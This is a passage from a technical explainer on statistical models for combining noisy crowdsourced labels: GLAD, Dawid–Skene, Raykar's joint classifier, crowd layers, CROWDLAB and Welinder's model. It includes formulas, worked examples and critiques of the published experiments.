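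GLAD multiplies ability by the item's easiness, whereas the Rasch model subtracts the item's difficulty from ability. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) points out that GLAD's curve of the probability of a correct label against ability therefore always passes through 50% at an ability of zero. A harder item makes this curve flatter, while in the Rasch model it moves the whole curve to the right. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) objects that GLAD violates "the principle of invariant comparison", the requirement that a comparison between two people should not depend on which items they answered. In the Rasch model, two people with abilities 2 and 0.5 differ by 1.5 in log odds on every question. In GLAD they differ by 3 on the easy item and by 0.3 on the hard one.

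The better form depends on what makes the items hard. When an image is too blurred to read, people guess, so GLAD's limit of 50% is right for a yes-or-no question. Other items are misleading. In the Rasch model, someone with ability 0.5 has only a 38% chance of being right on an item of difficulty 1, so most people with that ability will choose the wrong answer. GLAD cannot represent such an item, because it gives everyone with a positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right on every item. Whitehill and colleagues' talk lists these "tricky" questions as future work, with the plural of *octopus* as the example.

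### Does modelling difficulty help?

Whitehill and colleagues first tested GLAD on data generated by the model itself, which is a best case because such data satisfy all of its assumptions. They simulated 2,000 images and between 4 and 20 annotators. The estimated abilities and easiness values came closer to the true ones as annotators were added. GLAD also made fewer errors than majority vote, especially when there were few annotators.

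A second simulation tested whether the difficulty parameter matters. Fifty annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everybody was right on every easy image. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. The talk reports an earlier run with 30 annotators and 5,000 images. The errors were:

| Method | 50 annotators | 30 annotators |
|---|---|---|
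| GLAD | 4.5% | 3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 8.4% | 8% |
| Majority vote | 11.2% | 9% |

The 25 to 1 ratio of good to bad annotators given for the 50-annotator run appears to be backwards. It would mean about 48 good annotators and 2 bad ones, and with 48 people who are each right at least 95% of the time, majority vote would make almost no errors. With 2 good annotators and 48 bad ones, majority vote would get about 21% of the hard images wrong and none of the easy ones, or about 10.5% overall, which is close to the reported 11.2%. The 10 to 1 ratio that the talk gives for the earlier run also appears to be backwards, because only the reverse ratio produces an error of about 9%. The simulated crowd therefore seems to consist almost entirely of people who are close to guessing on the hard images.

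The Dawid–Skene model has trouble in such a crowd because it averages each annotator's accuracy over easy and hard images. On average, a bad annotator is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%. In log odds these are weights of 1.21 and 3.66, so a good annotator counts for three bad ones. Everyone gets the easy images right, so the weights matter only on the hard images. There the correct weights are 0.16 and 2.94, and a good annotator should count for 18 bad ones. GLAD can explain the bad annotators' success on easy images by how easy the images are, and so keep its estimates of those annotators' ability low. It still does worse than the correct weights, which would give an error of about 1.5% with 2 good annotators.

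The experiments on real data used images labelled on Mechanical Turk. One set showed 100 "Greebles", computer-generated figures that somewhat resemble faces. Labellers had to tell males, whose horn-like organs point up, from females, whose organs point down, and the images were small enough that this took care. Ten people labelled each image, and Whitehill and colleagues repeatedly drew between two and eight of those labels at random. GLAD was more accurate than majority vote for every number of labels (p < 0.01). That significance level comes from 100 random draws from the same 1,000 labels, so it is weak evidence of how GLAD would do with other images or other people. Part of GLAD's advantage also comes from ties, which can occur when the number of labels is even and which majority vote can't resolve.

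In the other, harder set, twenty annotators judged whether each of 160 photographs of smiles showed a *Duchenne smile*, a smile of enjoyment that also activates a muscle around the eyes. Two certified experts in coding facial expressions supplied the gold labels, though the task is difficult even for experts. Using the annotators' 3,572 labels, GLAD classified 78.12% of the images correctly, compared with 71.88% for majority vote.

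These percentages correspond to 125 and 115 of the 160 images, and Whitehill and colleagues don't test whether the difference of ten is significant. Answering "not Duchenne" every time would have been right for 102 images, so majority vote got only 13 more right, even with 22 labels per image. Only twenty people did the labelling, so some of them must have labelled the same image more than once. GLAD treats these repeats as independent evidence, just as the Dawid–Skene model does with the first anaesthetist's three ratings.

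Whitehill and colleagues then added artificial labels to the smile data. They tried up to 5,000 random labels, more than the number of real ones, and separately up to 750 adversarial labels, which tended to be the opposite of the truth. Majority vote lost accuracy in both cases, and lost it steeply with the adversarial labels. GLAD lost much less, because it estimated abilities near zero for the random annotators and negative abilities for the adversarial ones.

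The experiments on real images compared GLAD only with majority vote, so they do not show that modelling difficulty helps. The Dawid–Skene model also gives little weight to random annotators and reverses the answers of adversarial ones, so it could have improved on majority vote without modelling difficulty. Only the simulation separates the effect of modelling difficulty from that of weighting annotators, and its sharp division into easy and hard images suits GLAD well.

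The talk also describes an experiment in which Whitehill and colleagues collected ten male-or-female labels for each of 10,000 photographs of faces and used some of the labels to train an automatic classifier. Labels from GLAD and from majority vote produced about equally good classifiers. They suggest that the task "may have been too easy", which is plausible, since weighting matters little when nearly everyone is right. GLAD did better after they reversed all the labels of some annotators. In later tests by Welinder and colleagues, GLAD sometimes did worse than majority vote.

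Researchers still use the model. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find faulty images in a data set, used an adapted version of GLAD to combine yes-or-no judgments from medical crowd workers. The adapted model also estimates its own error rate, at 8.4% for images with a suspected label error and 1.3% for both near-duplicates and off-topic images.

### Difficulty and bias in one model

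GLAD's main weakness is that a single ability parameter cannot represent an annotator's bias towards one answer. A 0 from annotator D, who rarely misses a 1, is much stronger evidence than a 1 from D, but GLAD treats the two answers as equally informative. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) notes that Dawid–Skene captures behaviour that depends on the class but leaves out difficulty, while GLAD does the reverse.

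The weakness is most serious when one class is rare, as with the spammer who always answers 0 and is right 95% of the time. On an item with an easiness of 1, an ability matching this accuracy gives the spammer a weight of 2.94, more than annotator A's 2.20. Several such spammers could outvote the competent annotators on every item that is truly a 1. The Dawid–Skene model would give their answers no weight.

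Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, put both kinds of parameter into one model. Each annotator has two abilities, a_j1 for items whose true label is 1 and a_j0 for items whose true label is 0. These are sensitivity and specificity expressed as log odds, for an item of average difficulty. Each item has a difficulty d_i, a discrimination h_i and a guessing probability g_i. When the true label is k,

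P(correct) = g_i + (1 − g_i) × logistic(h_i × (a_jk − d_i))

The older models are special cases of this one. Without the item parameters, it is the two-class Dawid–Skene model. With one ability per annotator, no guessing and every d_i set to zero, it has the form of GLAD, with discrimination serving as easiness. The full model also allows misleading items, since a large d_i can push the probability of a correct answer below 50%. Han and colleagues handle the remaining problem of reversed labels with a constraint that rules out adversarial annotators. Users can lift this constraint if they expect such annotators.

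They compared 18 versions on two sets of yes-or-no labels, one from dentists looking for decay in X-rays and one from online workers judging whether one sentence implied another. The first test generated artificial labels from each fitted model and checked whether the number of positive votes per item and per annotator resembled the real numbers. A model without item difficulty tends to fail this test when items differ in difficulty, because it predicts that all items of a class will receive a similar number of positive votes, apart from chance. Real data contain many items on which everyone agrees and many on which the annotators are split. The second test measured how well each model predicted left-out labels.

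The best version on both data sets had separate parameters for sensitivity and specificity, along with difficulty and discrimination, but no guessing parameter. The Dawid–Skene model and the versions with a single ability parameter, including GLAD's formula, did worse. For these data, annotator bias and item difficulty were both worth modelling. However, the tests measure how well a model describes the labels, which can improve without the model getting more of the true labels right.

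Difficulty is harder to model with more than two classes, because an item can be hard in different ways. Han and colleagues contrast a photograph of a border collie, which people may confuse with one other breed, with a picture in which nobody can tell what is shown. A single number cannot distinguish these cases. They also recommend simpler models, with one ability per annotator for both labels, when the two labels have no natural order, as when people say which of two brands they prefer.

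## Learning the annotators and a classifier together: Raykar's model

The Dawid–Skene model and GLAD use only the labels. If two lesions look almost identical on a scan, the labels on one have no effect on the estimate for the other. Raykar and colleagues wanted to use such resemblances, and they also needed software that could classify new lesions that no radiologist had labelled. In *Supervised Learning from Multiple Experts* (2009), Raykar, Yu and colleagues fitted the classifier and the annotators' reliabilities together, rather than estimating the true labels first and then training a classifier on them. In 2010 they extended the method to ratings and measurements.

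### Two coins and a logistic regression

Each item comes with *features* f_i, a list of measurements such as the size and shape of a lesion. A *logistic regression* turns them into a probability that the true label is 1:

r_i = P(z_i = 1) = logistic(v · f_i)

Here v · f_i is the sum of item i's features, each multiplied by a weight. The weights v are the same for all items, and training the classifier means choosing them.

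The annotators follow what Raykar and colleagues call a two-coin model. Each annotator tosses one of two biased coins, depending on the true label, to decide whether to answer correctly. The coins' probabilities are the sensitivity s_j and the specificity t_j, so this is the two-class Dawid–Skene model in other words. What is new is r_i, which replaces the single class frequency q and gives every item its own starting probability. The likelihood becomes

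L = Π_i [ r_i × P(labels on i | 1) + (1 − r_i) × P(labels on i | 0) ]

P(labels on i | 1) is the probability of all the labels that annotators gave item i if its true label is 1. It is again a product over the annotators who labelled the item.

EM starts from the vote shares and estimates the sensitivities and specificities by counting, as in the Dawid–Skene model. The M-step also trains the logistic regression, using the current probabilities T_i(1) as labels. The best weights v have no formula, so the algorithm improves them step by step. Each step uses the slope Σ_i [T_i(1) − r_i] × f_i, which moves the predictions r_i towards the current estimates T_i(1). The E-step applies Bayes' rule as before, with r_i in place of the class frequency.

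Priors on s_j and t_j let the user trust a particular expert more from the start, and a prior on v keeps the classifier's weights small. Any classifier that can learn from probabilities can replace the logistic regression, including a reward model when the items are pairs of chatbot answers. For a classifier that accepts only definite labels, Raykar and colleagues suggest copying each item, so that an item with a probability of 0.8 becomes eight copies labelled 1 and two labelled 0.

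### The classifier as one more annotator

The E-step is easier to understand in log odds. The classifier contributes v · f_i. An annotator who answers 0 contributes log((1 − s_j)/t_j), and one who answers 1 contributes log(s_j/(1 − t_j)). The difference between these two contributions is logit(s_j) + logit(t_j), where logit(p) is the log odds log(p/(1−p)). We can therefore start as if everyone had answered 0 and add the difference for each annotator who answered 1:

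log odds that z_i = 1  =  v · f_i + C + Σ_j l_ij × [logit(s_j) + logit(t_j)]

The constant C is the sum of log((1 − s_j)/t_j) over the annotators who labelled the item. An annotator's weight is the term in square brackets, which is zero for a spammer (s_j + t_j = 1).

Raykar and colleagues tested the model on five simulated radiologists, two experts and three novices. Their true sensitivities and specificities give these weights:

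| Radiologist | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expert) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.1 |
| 2 (expert) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| 3 (novice) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| 4 (novice) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| 5 (novice) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

The novices' weights add up to 2.3, so either expert outweighs all three together. Suppose only radiologist 1 and the novices have labelled a lesion, and its features are uninformative, so v · f_i is 0. If radiologist 1 answers 1 and the novices all answer 0, the lesion has an 86% probability of being malignant. If they swap answers, the probability is 26%. Majority vote would give the novices' answer both times.

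The classifier's score enters the sum in the same way as the annotators' labels, so the classifier acts as an extra annotator that labels every item and gives a confidence for each label. This matters most for items that only one person has labelled. Suppose that person has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 and answers 0. If the classes are equally common and there are no features, the item still has a 40% probability of being a 1, and the label provides hardly any information about the annotator because there is nothing to compare it with. Now suppose the classifier has learned from similar items and gives this one a 90% probability of being a 1. The combined probability is 86%, and the next M-step counts the label as 86% of a mistake, which lowers the annotator's estimated sensitivity.

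### Categories, ratings and measurements

With more than two classes, each annotator gets a full confusion matrix, as in the Dawid–Skene model, and a multi-class classifier supplies the starting probabilities. Raykar and colleagues give the example of lung nodules, which can be solid, part-solid or "ground glass".

Radiologists also rate how suspicious a lesion looks on a scale from 1 to 5. The model splits such a rating into four yes-or-no questions, namely whether it is above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. It handles each question with the two-class method and recovers the probability of a particular rating by subtraction:

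P(z_i = c) = P(z_i > c − 1) − P(z_i > c)

Since the questions have separate fits, nothing guarantees that these probabilities fall as c rises, and a difference can come out negative.

For measurements, such as the diameter of a colon polyp, the model assumes that each annotator reports the true value plus random noise. An annotator's *precision* is one divided by the variance of that noise. The algorithm averages the annotators' measurements, weighted by precision, and trains a linear regression on the result. It then re-estimates each annotator's precision from how far their measurements are from the regression's predictions, and repeats these steps.

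That distance includes the regression's error, which limits how well the method can separate good annotators from excellent ones. If the predictions are typically off by 2 millimetres, a radiologist who errs by 1 millimetre gets a precision of about 0.20, and one who errs by 0.3 millimetres gets about 0.24. If the method used their true precisions, the more careful radiologist would get roughly ten times the weight.

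The method still did well at ignoring terrible annotators. Raykar and colleagues simulated five radiologists measuring polyps of 2 to 15 millimetres, with typical errors ranging from 0.3 to 32 millimetres. On new examples, the resulting regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured diameters, the same as a regression trained on those diameters. Training on the plain average of the radiologists' estimates gave 0.55. But no real radiologist misjudges a polyp by 32 millimetres, and a plain average is especially vulnerable to errors of that size.

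### Tests on scans and sentences

Raykar and colleagues measure their classifiers by *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for calling an item a 1 varies. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen 0. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The main data set consists of 2,115 regions on mammograms, 497 of them malignant, each with 27 features and a biopsy result. The other contains 75 lesions on breast MRI scans, also with biopsy results. The classifiers had the following AUCs:

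| Data | Annotators | Joint fitting | Alternative | Biopsy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 5 simulated | 0.913 | majority vote, 0.882 | 0.915 |
| Mammograms | 8 simulated, 1 of them expert | 0.906 | majority vote, 0.884 | 0.915 |
| Mammograms | 5 simulated | 0.905 | two-stage fitting, 0.884 | not given |
| Breast MRI | 4 real | 0.879 | majority vote, 0.828 | 0.909 |

On the mammograms, joint fitting worked almost as well as having the biopsy results. The two-stage alternative first used EM to estimate the true labels without the features, then trained a logistic regression on the resulting probabilities. Joint fitting also estimated the true labels more accurately than this alternative, with an AUC of 0.972 against 0.921, so the features helped to estimate the true labels as well as to classify new lesions.

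However, Raykar and colleagues simulated all the mammogram annotators, using the two-coin model itself to generate their labels. Each simulated radiologist was therefore equally accurate on all lesions of the same class, and the radiologists' errors were independent, as the model assumes. The paper's AUCs for the mammogram classifiers were also computed on the same lesions used to train them. A logistic regression with 27 features can't overfit 2,115 examples very badly, but these AUCs don't measure performance on new patients.

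The MRI experiment is the only one that combines real annotators with a classifier. The classifier used eight features describing the shape of each lesion, and each of the 75 lesions was scored by a classifier trained on the other 74. The gain of 0.051 is large, but with 28 malignant lesions an AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.05. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that suggests, because both classifiers were tested on the same lesions. The estimated labels were hardly better than majority vote (0.944 against 0.937), so it isn't clear why the classifier trained with them improved so much more.

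Raykar and colleagues tried the version for ratings from 1 to 5 on the same scans, and it matched the correct rating for 47 of the 75 lesions, compared with 40 for majority vote. In *Annotation models for crowdsourced ordinal data*, Raykar and Yu later treated a rating as an expression of confidence about a yes-or-no truth. Each annotator gets a sensitivity and a specificity at every possible cut-off on the scale, and therefore an AUC, which can be used to rank annotators. Two radiologists may be equally good at telling lesions apart while one gives high ratings more freely, and in this model they differ only in their cut-offs. When seven radiologists rated 420 segments of colon, this model's estimated labels had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for majority vote.

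In the last test, 164 Mechanical Turk workers labeled 800 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first. Each pair had ten labels, so 94% of the possible labels were missing. EM was more accurate than majority vote and needed fewer annotators to reach a given accuracy. But Raykar and colleagues describe no features for the sentences and report only the accuracy of the estimated labels. The result therefore supports weighting the annotators, which Dawid and Skene's model already did, but is not evidence for joint training.

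### Expertise that depends on the item

Raykar and colleagues assume that annotators' errors are independent given the true label, and that each annotator is equally accurate on all items of the same class. They acknowledge that both assumptions are simplifications. In practice, training and experience make some radiologists better at finding particular kinds of lesion. Raykar and colleagues suggest letting sensitivity and specificity depend on an item's difficulty and features, but warn that this adds many parameters.

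Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, built a model in which expertise varies with the item. In the fuller account by Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, the probability of a correct label is

P(l_ij = z_i) = logistic(u_j · f_i + e_j)

e_j sets annotator j's general accuracy, and the weights u_j describe how that accuracy varies with the features. If one feature measures blur, the model can represent a radiologist whose accuracy depends more on blur than their colleagues' does. The model also relaxes the independence assumption a little, because annotators can all make more mistakes on blurred images without violating it, as long as blur is among the features.

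This requires many more parameters. With 27 features, each annotator needs 28 instead of two. The extra parameters do not always help. In *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019) compared methods on the sentence pairs by *F1*, a score that is high only if a method finds most of the true 1s and is usually right when it answers 1. Yan and colleagues' model scored 90.4, below majority vote at 91.9 and Raykar's model at 92.5. Li and colleagues' own model, in which one neural network predicts the label and another predicts each annotator's reliability on each item, scored 93.0.

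### Neural networks and the crowd layer

A neural network can learn directly from images or text, without hand-made features such as the 27 measurements of a lesion. But combining it with EM is awkward, because every M-step involves training the network. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, found that one round of EM per pass through the data usually worked, although the best schedule varied between data sets. They then proposed a *crowd layer*, which does not use EM.

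The network's normal output is a probability for each class. The crowd layer multiplies these probabilities by a separate matrix for each annotator and converts the result into a prediction of the label this annotator will give. Training adjusts the network and all the matrices together until the predictions match the labels the annotators gave. If someone often labels streets as highways, that person's matrix can account for the habit, so it no longer distorts the network's normal output. After training, one removes the crowd layer and uses the normal output as the classifier.

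The network could also learn a scrambled version of the classes and still fit the labels, because the matrices can unscramble it. Rodrigues and Pereira avoid this by starting with matrices that leave the network's output unchanged, which assumes at first that every annotator is right. They also keep the layer small, because adding even one extra set of parameters to the matrices caused problems.

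They tested the method on 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats, with five simulated annotators, and on photographs of eight kinds of scene. For the scenes, Mechanical Turk workers gave 1,000 training images an average of 2.5 labels each and were right 69% of the time. The networks reached these accuracies on new images:

| Training method | Dogs and cats | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then network | 71.4% | 76.7% |
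| Dawid–Skene, then network | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| Network and annotators together, with EM | 80.2% | 82.7% |
| Network and annotators together, with crowd layer | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| True labels | 84.9% | 90.0% |

Joint training with EM improved on the two-stage Dawid–Skene method by 3.4 and 1.9 percentage points. The crowd layer's further gain over EM is smaller than the variation between runs, so its main advantage is that training is simpler and takes less compute.

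Crowd-layer training also has a theoretical advantage. EM multiplies the probabilities of all the labels on an item, which is valid only if the annotators err independently. Crowd-layer training scores the prediction for each label separately, so it does not require independence, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024). That paper relies on *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* (Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu, 2023), which proved that such training can recover both the true classifier and the annotators' confusion matrices, even from a finite number of items when each annotator has labelled only some of them. However, because each annotator has a single matrix, their error rates still can't vary among items of the same class.

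### CROWDLAB

Many practitioners already have a classifier and do not want to rebuild its training procedure. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) combines the predictions of any trained classifier with the annotators' labels in a weighted average, without EM. The method first trains the classifier on majority-vote labels. It then uses *held-out* predictions, meaning that each item's prediction comes from a copy of the classifier that was not trained on that item.

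CROWDLAB next turns each label into a set of probabilities. It gives the chosen class a probability P, the average rate at which annotators agree with the majority, and divides the rest evenly among the other classes. The weight of annotator j is

1 − (1 − agreement_j) / (1 − baseline)

where agreement_j is how often j agrees with others who labelled the same items, and the baseline is how often the most common class matches the majority label. An annotator who agrees with others no more often than this baseline gets no weight. The classifier's weight follows the same formula, using its agreement with majority vote, and CROWDLAB then multiplies it by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

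In a two-class data set with an average of two labels per item, a baseline of 50% and P = 90%, an annotator who agrees with others 80% of the time has a weight of 0.6. A classifier that matches the majority 90% of the time has a weight of 0.8 × √2, or 1.13. If the classifier gives an item a 95% probability of being a 1 and the only label is a 0 from this annotator, the weighted average probability of a 1 is 66%, so the answer is 1. If four such annotators label the item 0, the average falls to 37% and the answer is 0.

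CROWDLAB estimates far fewer parameters than the Dawid–Skene model, so it suits data sets with one or two labels per item. It usually did better in Goh and colleagues' own benchmarks. But because CROWDLAB averages the annotators' evidence, the average can never exceed P, however many annotators agree on a label. The two-coin model multiplies the evidence, so ten independent and fairly good annotators can make the answer almost certain.

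### Recent methods

Neural methods need many labels. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) reduces this need by first training a network on many related tasks. The network learns a representation of the items in which EM works well with only a few noisy labels. *REALM* (2026) trains a language model on noisy labels and jointly estimates each annotator's reliability, without gold labels.

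*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* compares several joint methods on six data sets of images, text and music. AnnotMix, a network that trains on blends of items and annotators as well as on the originals, had the best F1. But it was poorly *calibrated*, meaning its stated confidence did not match how often it was right. No method in the comparison was significantly better than training on majority-vote labels in both F1 and calibration.

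That comparison did not tune each method's settings, and tuning can change the ranking. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, tested 13 methods on 35 real data sets. On one of them, the crowd layer came first with default settings but fifth after tuning, while another method rose from ninth to first. Tuning normally requires items with true labels, which are missing here. Herde and colleagues found that noisy labels can also be used for tuning, though they warn that this can fail when the errors are systematic.

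### When the classifier learns the annotators' mistakes

Systematic annotator errors are the main danger of joint training. The log-odds formula treats the classifier's score as separate evidence, even though the classifier was trained on the same annotators' labels. This is valid only if the annotators' errors don't depend on the features among items with the same true label.

Suppose that one kind of malignant lesion looks harmless, so most annotators in a large project call it benign. A flexible classifier trained on their labels may learn to give such lesions a 5% probability of malignancy. Annotator A from the earlier example recognises one of these lesions and answers 1, while B and C answer 0. Without the classifier, and with equally common classes, A outweighs the other two and the probability of malignancy is 80%. With the classifier's odds of 1 to 19 as the prior instead, the probability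 falls to 17%. The M-step then treats A's correct answer as a probable false alarm, lowers A's estimated specificity and trains the classifier on the wrong answer again.

A simple classifier offers some protection because it may be unable to single out these lesions, but a neural network usually can. The problem gets worse if the annotators' accuracy can also vary with the features. Suppose a group of items has a probability r of being 1 and an annotator labels them correctly with probability a. The probability that the annotator answers 1 is r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a), which stays the same if we replace r by 1 − r and a by 1 − a. If we do this for all annotators at once, the probability of their joint labels also stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from the labels whether most annotators are right or wrong about this group. Which answer the model gives depends only on its prior, its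 starting point or its limited flexibility.

A better fit does not guarantee better labels either. Li and colleagues found that with long enough training, the estimated labels became less accurate while the training objective was still improving, so they had to stop early. Held-out predictions, as in CROWDLAB, prevent a classifier from memorising an item's label, but if annotators make the same mistake on similar items, the classifier will learn it from those. Raykar and colleagues also propose using the estimated label probabilities to evaluate other classifiers. A classifier that had learned the same mistakes would get an undeservedly high score, much like the veterinary software whose own vote helped to decide what was correct.

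*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* includes an experiment on errors that all annotators share. For 10% of the training items in two data sets, the experiment shifted every annotator's label in the same way, so that those who had been right now agreed on a wrong answer. Compared with a network trained on majority vote, only one method both memorised fewer of the false labels and made better predictions on clean test items, and its improvement on the test items was not significant. That method starts with easy items and adds harder ones as the classifier's estimated ability grows. The false labels fell on random items, so a network could only memorise them one by one. When shared mistakes follow a visible pattern, as with the harmless-looking lesions, the classifier can also repeat them on new items.

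## Annotators who see different things: Welinder's multidimensional model

Yan and colleagues let an annotator's accuracy depend on an item's features, but someone has to measure those features first. Welinder and colleagues' model instead uses the labels alone to estimate a few hidden features of each item and the weight each annotator gives to each feature. Like GLAD, it applies to yes-or-no questions, but it also represents annotator bias.

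### From the true label to the answer

The model describes labelling as a process in four steps.

1. The true label z_i and chance together produce the item's *hidden position* x_i, a list of one or more numbers. For a photograph of a bird, these might reflect beak shape, plumage colour and tail length. In each dimension, x_i follows a normal distribution centred on +1 if the true label is 1 and on −1 if it is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. This spread covers everything else that affects the photograph, such as pose, weather and viewpoint.
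2. Annotator j sees only a blurred version of the position, x_i plus random noise with standard deviation σ_j. The noise stands for things like poor eyesight or inattention.
3. The annotator combines the dimensions into a single number, using the weights in their *direction* w_j.
4. The annotator answers 1 if this number reaches their *threshold* τ_j, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging over the noise gives the probability of a 1:

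P(l_ij = 1) = Φ( (w_j · x_i − τ_j) / σ_j )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, which is 50% at zero. The formula separates three things that a single accuracy mixes together. The noise σ_j measures competence, the direction w_j describes expertise, and the threshold τ_j is the annotator's bias. For example, with one dimension and two items whose true label is 1, three annotators would answer 1 with these probabilities:

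| Annotator | Easy item (x = 1) | Hard item (x = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.3, threshold 0 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| Noise 1.5, threshold 0 | 75% | 55% |
| Noise 0.3, threshold 0.5 | 95% | 16% |

The third annotator sees the items as clearly as the first but needs more evidence to answer 1. This annotator answers consistently on the hard item, but the answer is usually wrong.

An item's difficulty depends on its position, not on a separate parameter. An item is hard if it is close to the *decision boundary*, the set of positions at which an annotator is equally likely to answer 0 or 1. With two dimensions, annotators can have boundaries that run in different directions, so the same item can be easy for one person and hard for another. Suppose an item of class 1 is at 1 on the first dimension and −0.2 on the second, and two annotators both have noise of 0.3 and a threshold of 0. The annotator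 who looks only at the first dimension is almost certain to answer 1, while the one who looks only at the second answers 1 25% of the time.

An item's position can also fall on the wrong side of the boundary. In one dimension, this happens to about 11% of items, such as a duck that looks more like a goose in a particular photograph. Unlike GLAD, the model therefore allows for misleading items, which most annotators get wrong. Because everyone sees the same photograph, the accuracy of a majority vote among unbiased annotators approaches only 89% as their number grows, rather than the 100% of Condorcet's theorem.

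### Competence and bias in signal detection theory

With one dimension, the model is a standard case of *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to separate how well an observer can detect a signal from how readily the observer reports one. The theory measures the first by the *sensitivity index* d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two classes divided by the total spread of what the observer sees. (This is a different quantity from the sensitivity s_j.) In Welinder's model the centres are 2 apart and the spread combines the variation between items, 0.8² = 0.64, with the annotator's noise:

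d′ = 2 / √(0.64 + σ_j²)

An annotator with noise of 0.3 has a d′ of about 2.3, and one with noise of 1.5 has a d′ of about 1.2. If both are unbiased, the first is right 88% of the time and the second 72%. Even an annotator with no noise has a d′ of only 2.5.

When the true labels are known, d′ and the bias follow directly from an annotator's error rates. Write Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of Φ, h for the hit rate (the sensitivity s_j) and f for the false-alarm rate (1 − t_j). Then

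d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f),  and  bias λ = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f)]

A positive λ means the annotator avoids false alarms, and a negative λ means the annotator avoids misses. Annotator D from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, which gives a d′ of 1.9 and a λ of −0.7.

The second and third annotators in the table both recognise 72% of the items whose true label is 1, but they miss the rest for different reasons. The second misses them because of noise and has a false-alarm rate of 28%, while the third misses them because of a high threshold and has a false-alarm rate of only 4%. Telling the third annotator to be less strict could fix the problem, but it would not help the second.

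### Fitting the model

Welinder and colleagues do not use EM. They look for the single most probable combination of positions, directions and thresholds, which means maximising

Σ_i log prior(x_i) + Σ_j log prior(w_j, τ_j) + Σ_ij log P(l_ij)

The last sum runs over all the labels. The algorithm alternates between two steps, both using gradient ascent. The first holds the item positions fixed and improves the annotators' directions and thresholds. This amounts to a separate regression for each annotator, with the hidden positions as features. The second holds the directions and thresholds fixed and improves the positions. The procedure usually converges within 20 rounds. In one dimension, the estimated true label is then 1 if x_i is positive and 0 if negative.

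The algorithm estimates the ratios w_j/σ_j and τ_j/σ_j rather than the three parameters separately, so a competent annotator has large weights. The priors are broad, with a standard deviation of 3, and are centred on 1 for the weights and 0 for the thresholds. Welinder and colleagues chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily" and report that changing them made little difference.

Unlike EM, this procedure estimates a single position for each item. The annotator estimates therefore do not reflect uncertainty about the positions, which matters most when items have few labels.

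### Tests with known answers

The first tests used data generated by the model, with 500 items and between 4 and 20 annotators. The estimates came closer to the true parameters as the number of annotators grew, and estimating two-dimensional positions took more labels than estimating one-dimensional ones. The model's estimated labels were slightly but consistently more accurate than those of majority vote, Dawid–Skene and GLAD.

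Welinder and colleagues then made the annotators' biases more varied. GLAD did worse than majority vote once the thresholds had a standard deviation of about 0.8. At that point, roughly a fifth of the annotators have a threshold beyond the centre of one of the classes, so they mislabel a typical item of that class more often than not. The Dawid–Skene model did worse as the share of hard items rose.

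The clearest test of the parameters on real images used 180 fuzzy ellipses, each at a different angle. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each was more vertical than horizontal. The angle gives an objective measure of difficulty, since an ellipse at exactly 45 degrees has no right answer. The estimated positions matched the angles well, and ellipses near 45 degrees had positions close to zero. The estimates of competence and bias also matched the values of d′ and λ calculated from each worker's actual hits and false alarms. The labels alone can therefore be enough to separate competence, bias and difficulty, at least for a task with one obvious dimension and 20 labels per item.

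A harder task used 200 photographs, half of Indigo Buntings and half of Blue Grosbeaks, two blue birds that are easy to confuse. Forty annotators per photograph judged whether it showed an Indigo Bunting, and Welinder's model was more accurate than the other three methods. The public version of this data set, Bluebirds, has 108 photographs and 39 annotators. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) reports that these annotators were right 63.6% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right on about 96% of the photographs. The majority was actually right on 75.9%, according to Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) in *Crowdsourcing Utilizing Subgroup Structure of Latent Factor Modeling*. The annotators must therefore tend to make mistakes on the same photographs, as Welinder's model predicts.

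Welinder (2011) published the model's code as the *Caltech UCSD Binary Annotation Model (CUBAM) toolbox*, so others could test it. Sheshadri and Lease (2013), in *SQUARE*, ran the model on seven sets of yes-or-no labels, most of them unrelated to images. Its average accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 82.2% for Dawid–Skene, 79.2% for majority vote and 78.7% for GLAD. The extra parameters brought no overall gain over Dawid–Skene.

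Sheshadri and Lease also replaced the real labels with simulated ones. When the simulated workers averaged 65% accuracy, Welinder's model reached 67.6%, barely above majority vote at 67.2%, while Dawid–Skene reached 85.3%. But each simulated worker was equally accurate on every item, so there were no hidden dimensions to find. The result shows how much accuracy is lost by using the model on data that lack its extra structure, rather than how well it handles noisy annotators in general.

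### Greebles and ducks

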